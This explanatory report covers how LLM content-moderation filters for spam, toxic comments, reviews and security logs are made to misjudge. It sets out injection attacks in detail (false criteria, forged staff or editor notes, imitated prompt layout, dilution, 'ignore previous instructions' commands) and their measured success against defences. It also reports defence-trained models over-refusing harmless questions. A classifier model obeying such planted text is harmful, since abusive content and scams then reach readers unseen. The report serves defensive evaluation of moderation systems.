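# Label flips in automated content moderation: how language-model filters for spam, toxic comments and reviews are made to misjudge

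## How language models screen messages, comments and reviews

Content moderation means deciding which of the things people write online others may see. Mail providers divert spam, newspapers hold back abusive comments, and review sites hide praise that businesses have paid for. Software has done part of this work for decades. According to a history published in July 2026 by EFF, the American digital-rights group, early tools included spam filters, keyword blacklists and programs that recognise known abuse images and terrorist material by a digital fingerprint. By 2017 Facebook was using machine learning to find extremist posts. Platforms came to rely more on software in 2020, when the pandemic suddenly reduced the number of human moderators, and they continued to do so afterwards.

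The newest of these systems are language models, programs that learn to predict words from very large amounts of text. Larger models can also follow written instructions. As a classifier, a language model sorts each item into one of a few categories, such as spam or not spam. Language models appeal to platforms because there is so much text to screen. Google Maps published more than 1 billion reviews in 2025 and blocked or removed over 292 million, as Samantaray reported in *New ways we’re protecting businesses on Maps* (2026). But the writer of an item can often change its classification by altering the words, spelling or layout, without changing what a human reader understands. Such a change in classification is called a label flip.

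### One comment's way through the pipeline

Suppose a reader of a local newspaper's website writes, under an article about a refugee hostel, "People like you should be driven out of this town." Before deciding whether to publish the comment, the site passes it to an automated moderator. In the usual arrangement, as Yang, Malloy and colleagues describe it in *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (2026), this program labels the comment safe or unsafe, and the site may send it to a human moderator if the label is uncertain. The label is often based on the model's estimate of the probability that the comment breaks the rules. An operator might publish everything below 0.2, block everything above 0.9 and have people read the rest.

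Moderators call this sorting "triage", and a rule that sends uncertain items to people is a "confidence gate". Researchers also study where to set the gate. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and Ben-Porat (2026) trained an additional model to predict when a person should check a moderation model's verdict, based on the moderation model's probabilities and other signs of uncertainty.

Moderators mostly see items the software is unsure about, so a label flip can bypass them. If an altered version of the comment scores 0.05, the site publishes it without a moderator seeing it and then depends on readers to report it. Reports catch a good deal, but only after somebody has read the item. The review site Yelp removed over 193,700 reported reviews in the United States in 2025.

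The automated stage often uses several models in sequence, because large models are slow and expensive. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) says that in fields such as biology and self-harm, the company uses small, fast classifiers to pick out material that might matter, and a larger reasoning model examines only that. Even so, this safety reasoning took up to 16% of total computing power in some of the company's launches. *Filter-And-Refine* (2025) describes a similar setup in a working video-moderation system, where a lightweight router passes only high-risk videos to a large model. Cisco, which sells email security, has described adding a language model only for messages that its other detectors had rated suspicious with medium confidence.

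These cascades save money but make attacks easier, because a comment that the cheap router scores as harmless never reaches the large model. Testing the large model alone therefore cannot show how easily text gets past the whole system.

If the hostel comment falls in the uncertain band, a moderator reads it, perhaps with a language model's help. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline*, a 2026 survey by Kath, Badhe and colleagues, describes models that summarise long threads for moderators and draft the explanation that the comment's author will receive. Yelp reported that in 2024 its employees evaluated and removed over 24,500 reviews that language models had flagged for possible hate speech, lewd language or threats, about half of the reviews it removed for inappropriate content that year. By contrast, employees cannot override Yelp's separate recommendation software for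 an individual business. That software uses hundreds of signals about quality and user activity to decide which reviews to display prominently. Of roughly 22 million reviews contributed in 2025, the software recommended about 70% and did not recommend 17%; staff removed 11%, and users withdrew the rest.

The last stage is the appeal. The European Union's Digital Services Act, a law on the duties of online platforms, gives users the right to challenge moderation decisions. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' own channels in two years, and that the platforms reversed 30% of them. A reader who reported the hostel comment and saw it stay up can also go to an outside body. Euronews (2026) reported that one of these, Appeals Centre Europe, reviewed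 1,400 decisions to leave up reported hate speech and overturned 70% of them. Because people appeal the decisions they think are wrong, neither percentage is an error rate for moderation as a whole. The figures also don't separate the machine's mistakes from the moderator's or show whether an author had disguised the text.

An email administrator who doubts a filter's verdict can submit the message to Microsoft for another review, and since July 2025 a language model has written the explanation Microsoft sends back, according to a company post by soumyamishra (2025), *Submissions Response Using AI for Enhanced Result Explainability*.

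### Three kinds of classifier

The oldest kind of filter still in wide use is a small fine-tuned model. Engineers take a compact language model such as BERT, which Google released in 2018, and train it further on thousands of comments that people have labelled toxic or acceptable. The resulting model is fast and cheap to run, but it has no access to the written policy. It can only infer the rule from the examples, so when the rule changes, somebody has to relabel the examples and retrain the model. Kath and colleagues add that such models handle open slurs well but sarcasm and coded insults badly.

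Jigsaw, a unit of Google, will shut down its Perspective API, the best-known toxicity scorer of this generation, on 31 December 2026. In its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw explained that AI capabilities have evolved and that demand for a standalone tool has fallen. The shutdown will also affect researchers. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) describes the tool as the de facto standard for measuring toxicity automatically. Staff at Discourse, which makes forum software, have told users of its Perspective plug-in to move to general language models, which they describe as more flexible and cheaper.

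Dedicated safety models are larger. Developers make them by training a full language model specifically for screening. Meta's Llama Guard is the best-known family, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025 in two sizes, is another example. Both accept a written policy along with the content, so an operator can change the rules without retraining the model. OpenAI gives the example of a product-review site that writes a policy for spotting reviews that are likely fake.

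Mail providers have built their own dedicated models of this kind but have not published them. According to Google's *Email scams surge over the holiday*, a language model trained on phishing, malware and spam blocked 20% more spam in Gmail in 2024. Microsoft announced models to detect business email compromise, a fraud in which a stranger poses as a boss or supplier, and said they caught 140,000 emails a day. It then extended the approach to phishing in general. The phishing model has been running since April 2025 and blocks a million emails a day, according to Cohen (2025), in *Microsoft Defender for Office 365's Language AI for Phish*.

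The remaining kind involves no special training at all. An operator takes a general model, the sort that also writes essays and code, and puts the job description in its prompt. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) gives the form of such a prompt as a simple joining of texts:

input = instruction + policy + content

From that input the model assigns a probability to each possible label, here "violation" and "no violation". If the operator also includes some labelled examples, the model becomes an in-context classifier. In *ICL-Evader*, He, Huang and colleagues (2026) define the classifier's input as the task instruction followed by the examples and the new item, and its verdict as the label with the highest probability. Kath and colleagues report that three to five examples can help considerably. Samantaray reported that Google Maps now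 uses Google's general Gemini models to catch political commentary submitted as suggested edits to place names.

The model receives the operator's policy and the user's comment as one stretch of text, and nothing in its computation forces it to treat the comment only as material to judge. Attackers exploit this by adding instructions for how the classifier should answer. They may also be able to put these instructions outside the comment. The sample prompt in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* also contains the account's name, biography and recent posts, all written by the account holder.

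In practice, filters often combine several methods. Microsoft describes its mail filtering as a combination of large and small language models, older machine learning, and checks for forged senders and links with a bad reputation. Rewording a phishing email doesn't change its link, so the link check can still catch it. This layered filtering is one reason why a label flip achieved in a laboratory, where the classifier usually sees only text, may not work against a real mail filter.

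Screening has also moved onto the phone. *On-Device AI Against Scams* (Geewax and de Andrés, 2026) describes a project of Google DeepMind and Singapore's government technology agency in which small Gemma models check private chats for scams without sending the chats to a server. Google is also bringing Gemini-based warnings about scam messages to Android (Moon, *Android will use Gemini to warn you about scammy messages*, 2026). If a model misjudges a scam as safe, no warning appears, and the recipient may already have started to rely on these warnings.

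### What counts as a label flip

A label flip is a change in a classifier's verdict that somebody causes by altering the text without changing what it means to its human readers. It can run in either direction. Whitewashing turns harmful content into "acceptable", and smearing turns acceptable content into "harmful". To establish a flip one needs a pair, the original and the altered version, with a verdict on each and some assurance that people understand both the same way. (The phrase has another use in machine-learning security, for tampering with the labels in a model's training data. That is a different attack.)

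Classifiers also make many mistakes when nobody is trying to fool them. A survey by Kath and colleagues reports work by Zhang in which some instruction-following models, including Flan-T5, labelled too little text as abusive, while GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2-Chat labelled too much, apparently because safety training had made them cautious. Those models are old now and newer ones may err differently, but a threat that gets past a filter still does not show that its author disguised it. The survey also describes a study by Jaremko, which found that the same model can rate a sentence harmful under one wording of the operator's prompt and neutral under another. If an experimenter lets the prompt vary between the original and the altered text, some flips caused by the prompt will be counted as successful attacks.

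People disagree about some comments. "Sorry, I cannot do it for you" may be neutral or abusive depending on the tone of voice, as Irfan pointed out in another paper that Kath and colleagues cite. The hostel comment is a harder case, because a policy against threats of violence might permit it but a policy against calls to exclude people would not. If moderators disagree about a comment, an attacker has no settled label to flip, and a study that uses such comments partly measures how its annotators felt about the policy.

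Jailbreaking has a different goal from label flipping. A person who jailbreaks a chatbot wants it to produce what its makers trained it to refuse, while a person who flips a label has already written the harmful text and wants a third party to receive it. The techniques overlap, since planted instructions can serve both, but results for one do not necessarily apply to the other. Kath and colleagues report that models fine-tuned on social-media comments did poorly on the jailbreak attempts in ToxicChat, a collection of real queries to a chatbot. Models that detect jailbreak attempts well may likewise do poorly on comments.

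### What the attacker wants, and what the attacker knows

A spammer's message has to reach the recipient and still be understood, which limits how far the sender can mangle the text. Microsoft's list of aims for malicious email includes invoice fraud, diverting salaries and obtaining gift-card codes, all of which require the recipient to understand a request. The list also includes bland opening messages, sent only to find out whether an inbox is active and to start a conversation. These messages need no disguise, and letting one through is not a label flip, because the text contains nothing harmful.

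Someone who writes a toxic comment wants the target to feel it, so Yang and colleagues count an attack as successful only if human readers still find the text harmful while the software passes it as benign. They used human participants to test whether the text still seemed harmful, a check that many studies of evasion leave out. Without it, a comment scrambled into nonsense would count as a success if the software passed it.

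Fake reviews fit the definition least well. A review is usually fake because the writer was never a customer or was paid, and its text may be indistinguishable from that of an honest review. A human moderator who sees only the text may be no better than the model at spotting a fake. The attacker wants a good rating to stay up or a bad one to do harm; Samantaray mentions extortionists who post one-star reviews and demand payment to remove them. Smearing is harder for an attacker than whitewashing because it requires a way to alter or add to someone else's text.

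Which attacks work depends heavily on how much the attacker can learn about the filter. He and colleagues assume an attacker who knows nothing about the model and cannot test messages on it before sending. They argue that this is realistic because a burst of trial messages would set off alarms and get the account blocked. Yang and colleagues assume an ordinary account holder who gets three tries at submitting text and can see the verdict, sometimes with a confidence score. Both are black-box attacks, meaning that the attacker cannot see inside the model. Older methods that swap words or characters typically need many tries to find which ones affect the verdict. When He and colleagues allowed no tries, those methods had almost no effect on in-context classifiers.

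The attacker with the most access, called a white-box attacker, has the model itself and can calculate which change to the text will lower its score most. Anyone may download gpt-oss-safeguard, so an attacker can have this access to the filter of any site that runs it unmodified, though the site's own policy text may stay private. A filter that runs on a phone presumably raises a similar problem, since the phone's owner can test messages on it without the provider seeing. An attack is adaptive if its author revises it in response to the filter's verdicts or designs it around a known defence. Testing a defence only against fixed attacks is not a hard test.

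### How to count failures

Suppose a filter screens 1,000 comments, of which 100 are toxic. It marks 90 of the toxic comments and, by mistake, 5 acceptable ones. The 10 toxic comments it passes are false negatives, and the 5 acceptable ones it marks are false positives. Recall is the share of harmful items that the filter catches, here 90%. Precision is the share of marked items that are harmful, here 90 out of 95, or about 95%. Researchers often combine the two into an F1 score, their harmonic mean, which here is about 92%.

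Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 98.5%, and it is the least useful of these measures. A filter that passed everything would still be 90% accurate on these comments, with a recall of zero. The rarer the harmful content, the higher the accuracy of a filter that catches none of it. Cohen's post gives Microsoft's phishing model an accuracy of 99.9998% in identifying malicious messages, but doesn't give its recall or explain how the company decided which messages were truly malicious. A customer therefore cannot tell from this figure how much phishing gets through. The Digital Services Act obliges platforms to publish the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation, according to the European Commission, whose *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026) gives February 2026 as the due date for the first reports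 in a standard format. Readers of those reports will also need to know how much harmful content gets through.

The different kinds of classifier score similarly on text that no one has altered to fool them. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* gives the larger of its two dedicated models an F1 of 82.9% on a moderation test set from 2022, against 79.8% for gpt-5-thinking, a general reasoning model. On ToxicChat, the general model scored higher, 81.0% to 79.3%. OpenAI also acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform a model that reasons from the policy.

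Attacks need a further measure, and here the literature is a trap. Suppose a filter catches 90 of 100 toxic comments as their authors wrote them, and 27 of the same 100 after alteration. He and colleagues define two measures:

attack success rate = recall before − recall after = 90% − 27% = 63 percentage points

relative attack success rate = (recall before − recall after) ÷ recall before = 63 ÷ 90 = 70%

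Studies publish both kinds of figure as "attack success". A third team testing the same filter might count every altered comment that passes, including the 10 that the filter would have missed anyway, and report 73%. If the attacker could try three versions of each comment and needed only one to pass, the figure could rise to 98% (1 − 0.27³), assuming the tries were independent. They seldom are, and if the versions tend to pass or fail together, the figure may barely exceed 73%.

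The choice can also reverse a comparison between filters. Suppose a weaker filter catches 50 of the 100 comments before alteration and 10 after. It looks more robust in absolute terms, because it loses 40 points while the stronger filter loses 63. It looks less robust in relative terms, because it loses 80% of its catches while the stronger filter loses 70%. A buyer who cares about what reaches readers would want the counts after alteration, which are 27 for the stronger filter and 10 for the weaker one. The buyer would also want the false positives, because a filter that marks every comment as toxic has perfect recall even on altered comments.

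## Experiments with text that tells the classifier what to answer

The most direct way to lower a filter's recall is to add text meant for the filter. Suppose the person who wrote the hostel comment adds a sentence claiming that an editor has already checked it and found it harmless. Human readers still see the hostility and will probably find the extra sentence odd, but a language model may take the claim as fact and label the comment safe. Researchers call this prompt injection. The added text works either as an instruction to the model or as false evidence about the right answer.

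### Why planted text can change a label

Planted text can work because the classifier reads the operator's prompt and the comment as one sequence of tokens (short pieces of text). Most software separates commands from data by a fixed rule, so a spreadsheet doesn't delete a row when somebody types "delete this row" into a cell. Language models have no such rule and must infer which part of the sequence has authority from wording, position and layout, using statistical patterns learned in training. *Reasoning Hijacking* (Liu, Tang and Tung, 2026) treats this ambiguity between instructions and data as a basic weakness of applications built on language models.

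Putting the comment between tags or quotation marks gives only limited protection, because an attacker can write tags too. He and colleagues point out that a model doesn't parse a prompt's layout as strictly as a compiler parses code. The model can therefore mistake text that only resembles the operator's layout for part of it.

A planted command, such as an order to label the comment safe, conflicts with the operator's instructions, and the model has to resolve that conflict. A planted falsehood, such as a claim that the policy covers only threats against named people, avoids the conflict because the model still follows the operator's instructions but reaches the wrong answer from a false premise.

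### Training models to rank their instructions

Developers have concentrated on commands. They train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, which *IH-Benchmark* (2026) defines as which instruction prevails when sources of different priority conflict. The developer's or operator's standing instructions, called the system prompt, rank above what a user types, and documents and other outside material usually rank lower still. An operator can benefit from this training by putting the policy in the system prompt and the comment in a lower-ranked part of the input. If the operator pastes both into a single message, they have the same rank, and the model cannot use the hierarchy to separate them.

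The first instruction hierarchy to rely on training appeared in 2024. It had three levels and used GPT-3.5, according to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026). Its developers made up conflicts between instructions at different levels and trained the model to follow the higher-level one, first on examples and then with human feedback. Work continues on the strongest models, and *IH-Challenge* (2026) supplies a dataset for training them to do this.

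Two research defences, StruQ and SecAlign, apply the same idea to injected text. StruQ puts the data inside reserved markers and trains the model to follow only instructions outside them. SecAlign uses prompts that contain a planted instruction, and trains the model so that a response following the operator is more likely than one following the attacker.

Such training makes commands less effective but does not stop them altogether. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) cites several evaluations in which commercial models gave too much weight to a lower-ranked request and broke the system prompt's rules. The training also does not cover false statements about a comment, because a ranking settles conflicts between instructions and a false statement is not an instruction. The classifier is supposed to base its verdict on the comment's contents, which include the false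 statement.

Liu, Tang and Tung measured the size of this gap. They used 1,000 emails, 1,000 Wikipedia comments and 2,000 film reviews, each set split evenly between two labels such as toxic and non-toxic. They added to each item either a planted command or a passage that stated false criteria for the label and argued that the item did not meet them. Their attack success rate is the share of originally correct verdicts that changed. It combines changes in both directions, such as toxic to non-toxic and the reverse, so a spammer who only wants to get mail through might succeed more or less often than the figure suggests.

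On Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, a plain command to disregard the instructions changed 98.7% of the correct verdicts on toxic and non-toxic comments. Adding a warning against planted instructions to the operator's prompt reduced this to 4.7%. The warning did not help against false criteria, which changed 93.7% of verdicts without it and 94.2% with it.

The results were more mixed on models trained with StruQ or SecAlign. Under StruQ, the best of six command attacks changed 18.1% of verdicts on comments and 11.0% on reviews, while false criteria changed 47.3% and 56.1%. Under SecAlign, false criteria changed 15.2% of verdicts on comments, 22.8% on reviews and 55.3% on emails. A command attack that leads up to its order with a long invented conversation changed 84.8% of verdicts on emails under SecAlign. Liu and colleagues describe false criteria as the stronger attack overall. That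 holds for StruQ, but under SecAlign the invented conversation changed slightly more verdicts on average across the three tasks (34.5% versus 31.1%).

False criteria may also be harder for an operator to notice than planted commands. The team gave the spam classifier additional instructions, such as to reply in a particular data format, and checked whether it still followed them under attack. It kept to the format less than half the time with planted commands, but 98% of the time with false criteria, so the output looked normal even though the label was wrong. The model's attention did shift measurably from the operator's instructions to the planted text, which suggests that operators who can inspect the model's internals could detect the attack.

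These tests used open models of up to 30 billion parameters, and resistance varied by task. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, for example, was unusually hard to fool on toxic comments, but not on every task. The planted passages were long, about 200 tokens on average. People might skim past that much extra text in an email, but it would look strange in a comment under a newspaper article.

### The ICL-Evader experiments

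*ICL-Evader*, which He and colleagues published in January 2026, reports the fullest set of experiments on moderation tasks. The team built in-context classifiers for three tasks. They took 5,000 comments, half of them toxic, from three public competitions run by Jigsaw for the toxicity task. They combined 5,600 texts from search engines and social networks for the illicit promotion task, which covers advertisements for illegal goods and services. They used 4,360 short texts from a standard research collection for the sentiment task, where the attacker tried to make a negative text count as positive. The main classifier was Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, with 32 labelled examples in its prompt. The team repeated the best attacks on DeepSeek V3.1, a much larger model from August 2025.

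With no trial messages allowed, every altered text had to work the first time. He and colleagues tried three families of attack:

- False claims, which assert that the text belongs to the acceptable category.
- Imitated layout, in which the text copies the general look of a prompt's labelled examples, so that the model ends up judging a harmless passage the attacker has supplied.
- Dilution, which surrounds the harmful text with a large amount of harmless text.

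The first family relies on a false premise, and the second relies on the model's imprecise handling of layout. Dilution barely counts as an injection, because the added text doesn't have to mention the verdict. It works because the model's classification depends partly on how much of the text looks harmless, even though a single threat should be enough for a filter to act.

He and colleagues measure an attack's success by how much recall the classifier loses, the first of the two measures in the worked example of 100 toxic comments. The table gives each classifier's recall on unaltered text and how many percentage points it lost to the best version of each attack.

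| | Toxic comments | Illicit promotion | Negative sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.1 8B, recall before attack** | 88.4% | 95.7% | 95.3% |
| Lost to false claims | 69.2 | 78.9 | 95.3 |
| Lost to imitated layout | 88.4 | 95.7 | 95.3 |
| Lost to dilution | 83.2 | 47.9 | 95.3 |
| **DeepSeek V3.1, recall before attack** | 84.0% | 74.8% | 97.9% |
| Lost to false claims | 8.0 | 60.2 | 19.6 |
| Lost to imitated layout | 82.2 | 74.8 | 87.9 |
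| Lost to dilution | 40.8 | 14.5 | 97.9 |

The paper reports success rates of up to 95.3% on sentiment and 88.4% on toxicity. The success rate measures how much recall the classifier loses, so it cannot exceed the recall the classifier had before the attack. The Llama classifier originally caught 88.4% of toxic comments, and under the strongest attack it caught none. The relative success rate, the second measure, is 100% in both cases.

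False claims cut the small model's recall on toxicity by 69 points and the large model's by 8, which contradicts He and colleagues' description of the DeepSeek results as generally consistent with those on Llama. The large model still lost 60 points on illicit promotion, so it doesn't resist false claims on every task. Imitated layout carried over much better and removed nearly all of the large model's recall on two of the three tasks.

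The team also tried the older attacks that swap, misspell or rearrange words. These attacks depend on trial messages, so the team instead ran them on a stand-in, a BERT model trained for the same task with over 90% accuracy, and then sent the altered texts to the in-context classifier.

 

The best result on any task was a loss of 12 points. The comparison is fair for a spammer who gets one try. We can infer little from it about an account holder who can resubmit a comment and see the classifier's decision, because the older methods were designed for that situation.

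The results have two further limits. Sentiment is a weak stand-in for moderation, since a site has no reason to block a text merely for being negative. He and colleagues also left it to future work to test whether people would notice the alterations. A comment with several unrelated passages attached may get past the classifier and still fail as an insult, because nobody reads far enough or a moderator removes it on sight. Some of these successes might therefore not count under a strict definition of a label flip.

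### Defences inside the prompt

He and colleagues then tried to repair the classifier by changing only its prompt. The most effective single change was to add examples of attacks, with their correct labels, to the labelled examples in the prompt. On toxic comments, this cut the success rate of false claims from 62.2% to 4.6% and that of dilution from 83.2% to 26.2%, while accuracy on ordinary comments fell from 90.4% to 88.0%. (For false claims without the defence, the table shows 69.2% rather than 62.2%; the paper gives both figures.)

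The same measure was less reliable on illicit promotion, where false claims still succeeded 51.7% of the time. The attack examples did not help against imitated layout on any of the three tasks. This makes sense if the model is judging the wrong passage, because examples of how to judge don't show it which passage to judge.

A written warning that the text might contain false claims or hidden content helped much less. It reduced the success rate of false claims by at most 8.8 points on toxicity and had no effect on sentiment. The team also replaced the recognisable markers in the prompt, such as the word that introduces each example, with random strings. On its own, this failed completely against attacks that imitated the prompt's layout, because they did not depend on knowing the real markers.

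Combining the measures gave better protection but lowered accuracy more. With all three measures together, the toxicity classifier resisted all three attacks, but its accuracy on ordinary comments fell by 11.6 points. According to the abstract, a joint defence effectively mitigates every attack while lowering accuracy by less than 5 points. For toxicity, the full combination that stayed under that limit lowered accuracy by 4.2 points and left imitated layout as successful as before. For illicit promotion, neither of the full combinations in the paper's results met the limit. The sentiment results came closest to the abstract's claim. With a 2.5-point loss of accuracy, the defence nearly eliminated successful attacks using false claims or dilution, and it reduced the success rate of imitated layout from 95.3% to 42.5%.

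Oddly, in the toxicity tests, the classifier with the combined defence caught a larger share of diluted comments than of unaltered ones. It may have learned to treat the alteration as a sign of toxicity. That would help against attackers but would be unfair to anyone whose harmless comment happens to look similar. The team measured how much accuracy the filter lost on ordinary text, but that doesn't show how it treats a harmless comment that contains an innocent assurance or a long digression.

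None of these tests involved an attacker who knew about the defence. The attack examples in the prompt and the test attacks used different comments but came from the same three families. The fall from 62.2% to 4.6% therefore shows that a model can learn to recognise a kind of false claim after seeing examples of it in the prompt. An informed attacker would look for a kind that the examples leave out, and these experiments did not test how hard that would be.

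### Forged authority

Security teams face a similar problem with logs, the automatic records of traffic to a company's computers. Logs include text that intruders choose, such as the web addresses they request and the user names they try. If a language model sorts the entries into malicious and benign, an intruder can use this text to tell the model what to answer, much as a commenter can use a comment to instruct a moderation filter.

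In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) describe a May 2026 test of planted text on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. For each condition, they generated 200 artificial log entries and added the text to the 120 malicious ones. Text that claimed to come from the company's own security staff made the model label 68% of the malicious entries benign. Imitations of the log's structure or of an analyst's notes succeeded in 17% of cases. Direct commands to disregard the instructions never worked, nor did commands disguised as encoded text.

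The forged staff notes combined a request with a false claim to come from the security staff, which the failed commands lacked. The model cannot check this claim. It can only judge whether the sentence looks like something the staff would write, and the attacker controls how the sentence looks.

Marking each field of the log as untrusted data reduced the success rate of forged authority from 68% to 15%. Adding a program that removes suspicious phrases gave 22%, and restricting the model to a fixed set of answers gave 33%. With 120 malicious entries per condition, the difference between 15% and 22% could be chance, but the rise to 33% is less likely to be. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that a restricted choice of answers makes the model more likely to label doubtful cases benign, but they did not test this. The restriction doesn't protect a filter that can reply only "safe" or "unsafe", because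 the attacker wants one of those two answers.

Summaries were more vulnerable than labels. When the model described an entry in prose, imitated structure led it to omit or play down the attack in 96% of cases without defences and 38% with the tightest defences. It almost never wrote the word "benign", so a check for that word would have missed nearly all the failures. On platforms that give moderators machine-written summaries of long threads, planted text could distort the summary even after the classifier had correctly sent the thread for review.

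Pandey and Bhujang also built a simulator based on the results of earlier papers. It predicted that direct commands would get 92% of malicious entries past the undefended classifier, but the real model let none through. Success rates from a few years ago are evidently a poor guide to newer models. However, a plain command had a 98.7% success rate on Gemma 3 27B, so it is just as risky for an operator to assume that commands no longer work without trying them on the model in question.

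### Tests on models of late 2026

GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B are now old models. In *Ranked but Not Stopped*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on three models that providers were offering in late 2026: gpt-6-luna, Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-Flash. The models had to sort 200 news articles into world news, sports, business, and science and technology. For each article, the team picked a wrong topic at random and planted text in favour of it. An attack counted as a success only if the model chose that topic and had not already chosen it for the unaltered article.

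A forged note saying that editors had verified the article's category succeeded in 16% to 50% of attempts, depending on the model. A command to ignore all previous instructions succeeded much less often than the note on gpt-6-luna and Kimi-K3, even though the command also demanded complete certainty. Newer models thus repeat the pattern from the security logs, in which forged authority worked better than a direct order. Adding a claim of certainty to the forged note raised its success rate to 95–99% and increased the models' confidence in the false label.

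These figures probably overstate the risk for a careful operator, because no prompt in the experiment told the model to disregard instructions in the article. They may also understate it for some moderation tasks, since the toxicity of a comment is often harder to judge than the topic of a news article. Yao and colleagues found some support for this in tests on other subjects. On an easy task, telling apart companies, athletes, animals and films, Kimi-K3 gave the attacker's answer 36 times in up to 1,800 attempts. On a harder one, sorting questions into overlapping categories such as health and family, it did so 337 times. Qwen3.8-Flash's count rose from 52 to 521. Difficulty made little difference for gpt-6-luna, which gave the attacker's answer 739 times on the easy task and 801 times on the harder one.

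Liu, Tang and Tung compared five older models and found the opposite. The more accurately a model did a task on ordinary text, the more easily false criteria changed its verdicts. They suspect that models do well on easy tasks by relying on shortcuts, which an attacker can replace with other shortcuts. Both results may be right, since this one concerns false criteria and the other mostly concerns forged notes and commands. But an operator can't draw a simple rule from them for deciding which policies are most at risk.

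No published test in this group combines a late-2026 model with a real moderation policy, toxic comments and a well-defended prompt. The news experiment shows that planted text still changes the labels that current models assign, but not how often a comment would get past a particular site's filter.

### Renaming the labels and taking a vote

One proposed defence is to hide the names of the labels. If the classifier has learned from its examples to answer "good" or "bad", a planted instruction to answer "positive" no longer names a valid answer. The operator's software translates the reply back afterwards. Li and Shan (2025) call this Label Disguise Defense in *Semantics as a Shield*, where they tested it with 200 film reviews, eight pairs of substitute labels and nine model configurations. Every review contained the same planted command to give the wrong answer under the original label names.

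The results depended heavily on which words were chosen. Substitutes with a hint of sentiment, such as "happy" and "sad", did better on average than unrelated ones such as "cat" and "dog" in all nine configurations, but they beat the original labels in only three. In seven configurations, at least one of the eight pairs beat the original labels. But Li and Shan identified those pairs after seeing the results, and an operator would have to choose beforehand.

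GPT-5 classified 49.4% of the attacked reviews correctly with the original labels, about 61% with "happy" and "sad", and 1.9% with a pair of punctuation marks. GPT-4o mini classified 89.0% correctly with the original labels, and no substitute pair improved on that.

Disguising the labels lowered GPT-4o mini's score on attacked reviews by almost 6 points. The model scored 89.0% when its prompt contained examples with the ordinary labels, and 83.1% when the examples used sentiment-like substitutes. Li and Shan explain that the defence could have looked successful if they had compared it only with a prompt containing no examples, where the model scored 82.5%.

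The records include no matching test on reviews without planted text, so a low score could mean either that the attack worked or that the new labels confused the model. The experiments also did not include an informed attacker. An attacker who guessed the substitute words could tell the model to answer with them, and a false claim about the review's content would not need to name a label at all.

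Another approach is to ask the model several times. *SecInfer* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence that generates five responses under differently worded instructions, discards any that do not fit the operator's task, and takes the most common of the rest. The paper tests it against six attacks designed with knowledge of the defence, and reports that it was highly effective. Most of the planted tasks had nothing to do with the real one, so the attacker's answers were easy to recognise and discard.

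The defence loses that advantage in moderation. An attacker who wants a toxic comment published needs the answer "safe", which is also a legitimate answer to the operator's question. According to a footnote in the paper, the defence is ineffective when the planted task and the real task are of the same type and share a set of answers. The experiments include spam and hate detection only as tasks the attacker plants, not as tasks the defence protects. A buyer who saw only the low attack success rates could easily miss these limitations.

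### Detectors that react to words

An operator can also put a separate detector in front of the classifier to look for planted text. Detectors learn from collections of attacks, which tend to share certain words, so they may flag an innocent customer who writes "ignore the earlier reviews, the new owners are lovely".

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, tested five prompt-attack detectors on harmless text. LakeraGuard wrongly flagged 9.1% of ordinary prompts and 58.5% of 113 harmless prompts containing words that are common in attacks. For ProtectAIv2, the rate rose from 13.8% to 53.9%. Meta's PromptGuard2 did much better, with 7.4% and 11.5%. The other two detectors flagged about 65% of the ordinary prompts.

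The ordinary prompts and the 113 test prompts came from different collections, so the suspicious words may not explain the whole increase. Rerunning the 113 prompts without those words gives a cleaner comparison. ProtectAIv2's false alarms fell from 53.9% to 23.8%, and PromptGuard2's from 11.5% to 1.7%, but LakeraGuard's fell only from 58.5% to 47.7%. The words account for more than half of ProtectAIv2's false alarms but less than a fifth of LakeraGuard's, so LakeraGuard must have been reacting mostly to something else in the prompts.

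Training the classifier itself can introduce a similar bias. Li and colleagues gave models two harmless exam questions in a row. In one set, a version of Llama 3 with StruQ training refused 6% of the first questions and 90% of the second, while the original model refused 4% of the second. The defence had apparently trained the model to reject whatever comes late in a prompt. The experiment measured refusals to answer exam questions, not toxicity labels on comments, but the text to be judged usually comes last in a moderation prompt, so an operator would want to check for this effect.

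When attacks are rare, even a modest false alarm rate means that most alarms are false. Suppose a site receives 100,000 comments a day, ten of which contain planted text. A detector with PromptGuard2's false alarm rate on ordinary prompts, 7.4%, would flag about 7,400 comments without planted text and find at most ten attacks. The rate on real comments might be lower, but it would have to be far lower before moderators could check every alarm.

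According to *MPIDetector* (2026), test collections typically contain planted texts but no harmless ones, so they cannot be used to measure false positives. He et al. see false positives as a particular difficulty with false claims, because assertive statements are common in harmless messages and a filter that blocked them aggressively would stop too many innocent people from posting.

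## Experiments with rewording that keeps the harmful meaning

A reader may notice text that an attacker has planted in a message, and a detector can search for it. Rewording avoids this risk because it adds nothing to the message. If the writer of the hostel comment rewords the call to drive the refugees out, the site receives an ordinary sentence, and its classifier has to recognise the same hostility in different words.

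### Why wording affects the verdict

A classifier learns from examples, so words that are common in toxic comments make it more likely to flag a text, even one where they are harmless. A model may therefore label two comments with the same meaning differently, even if it can correctly explain what both mean.

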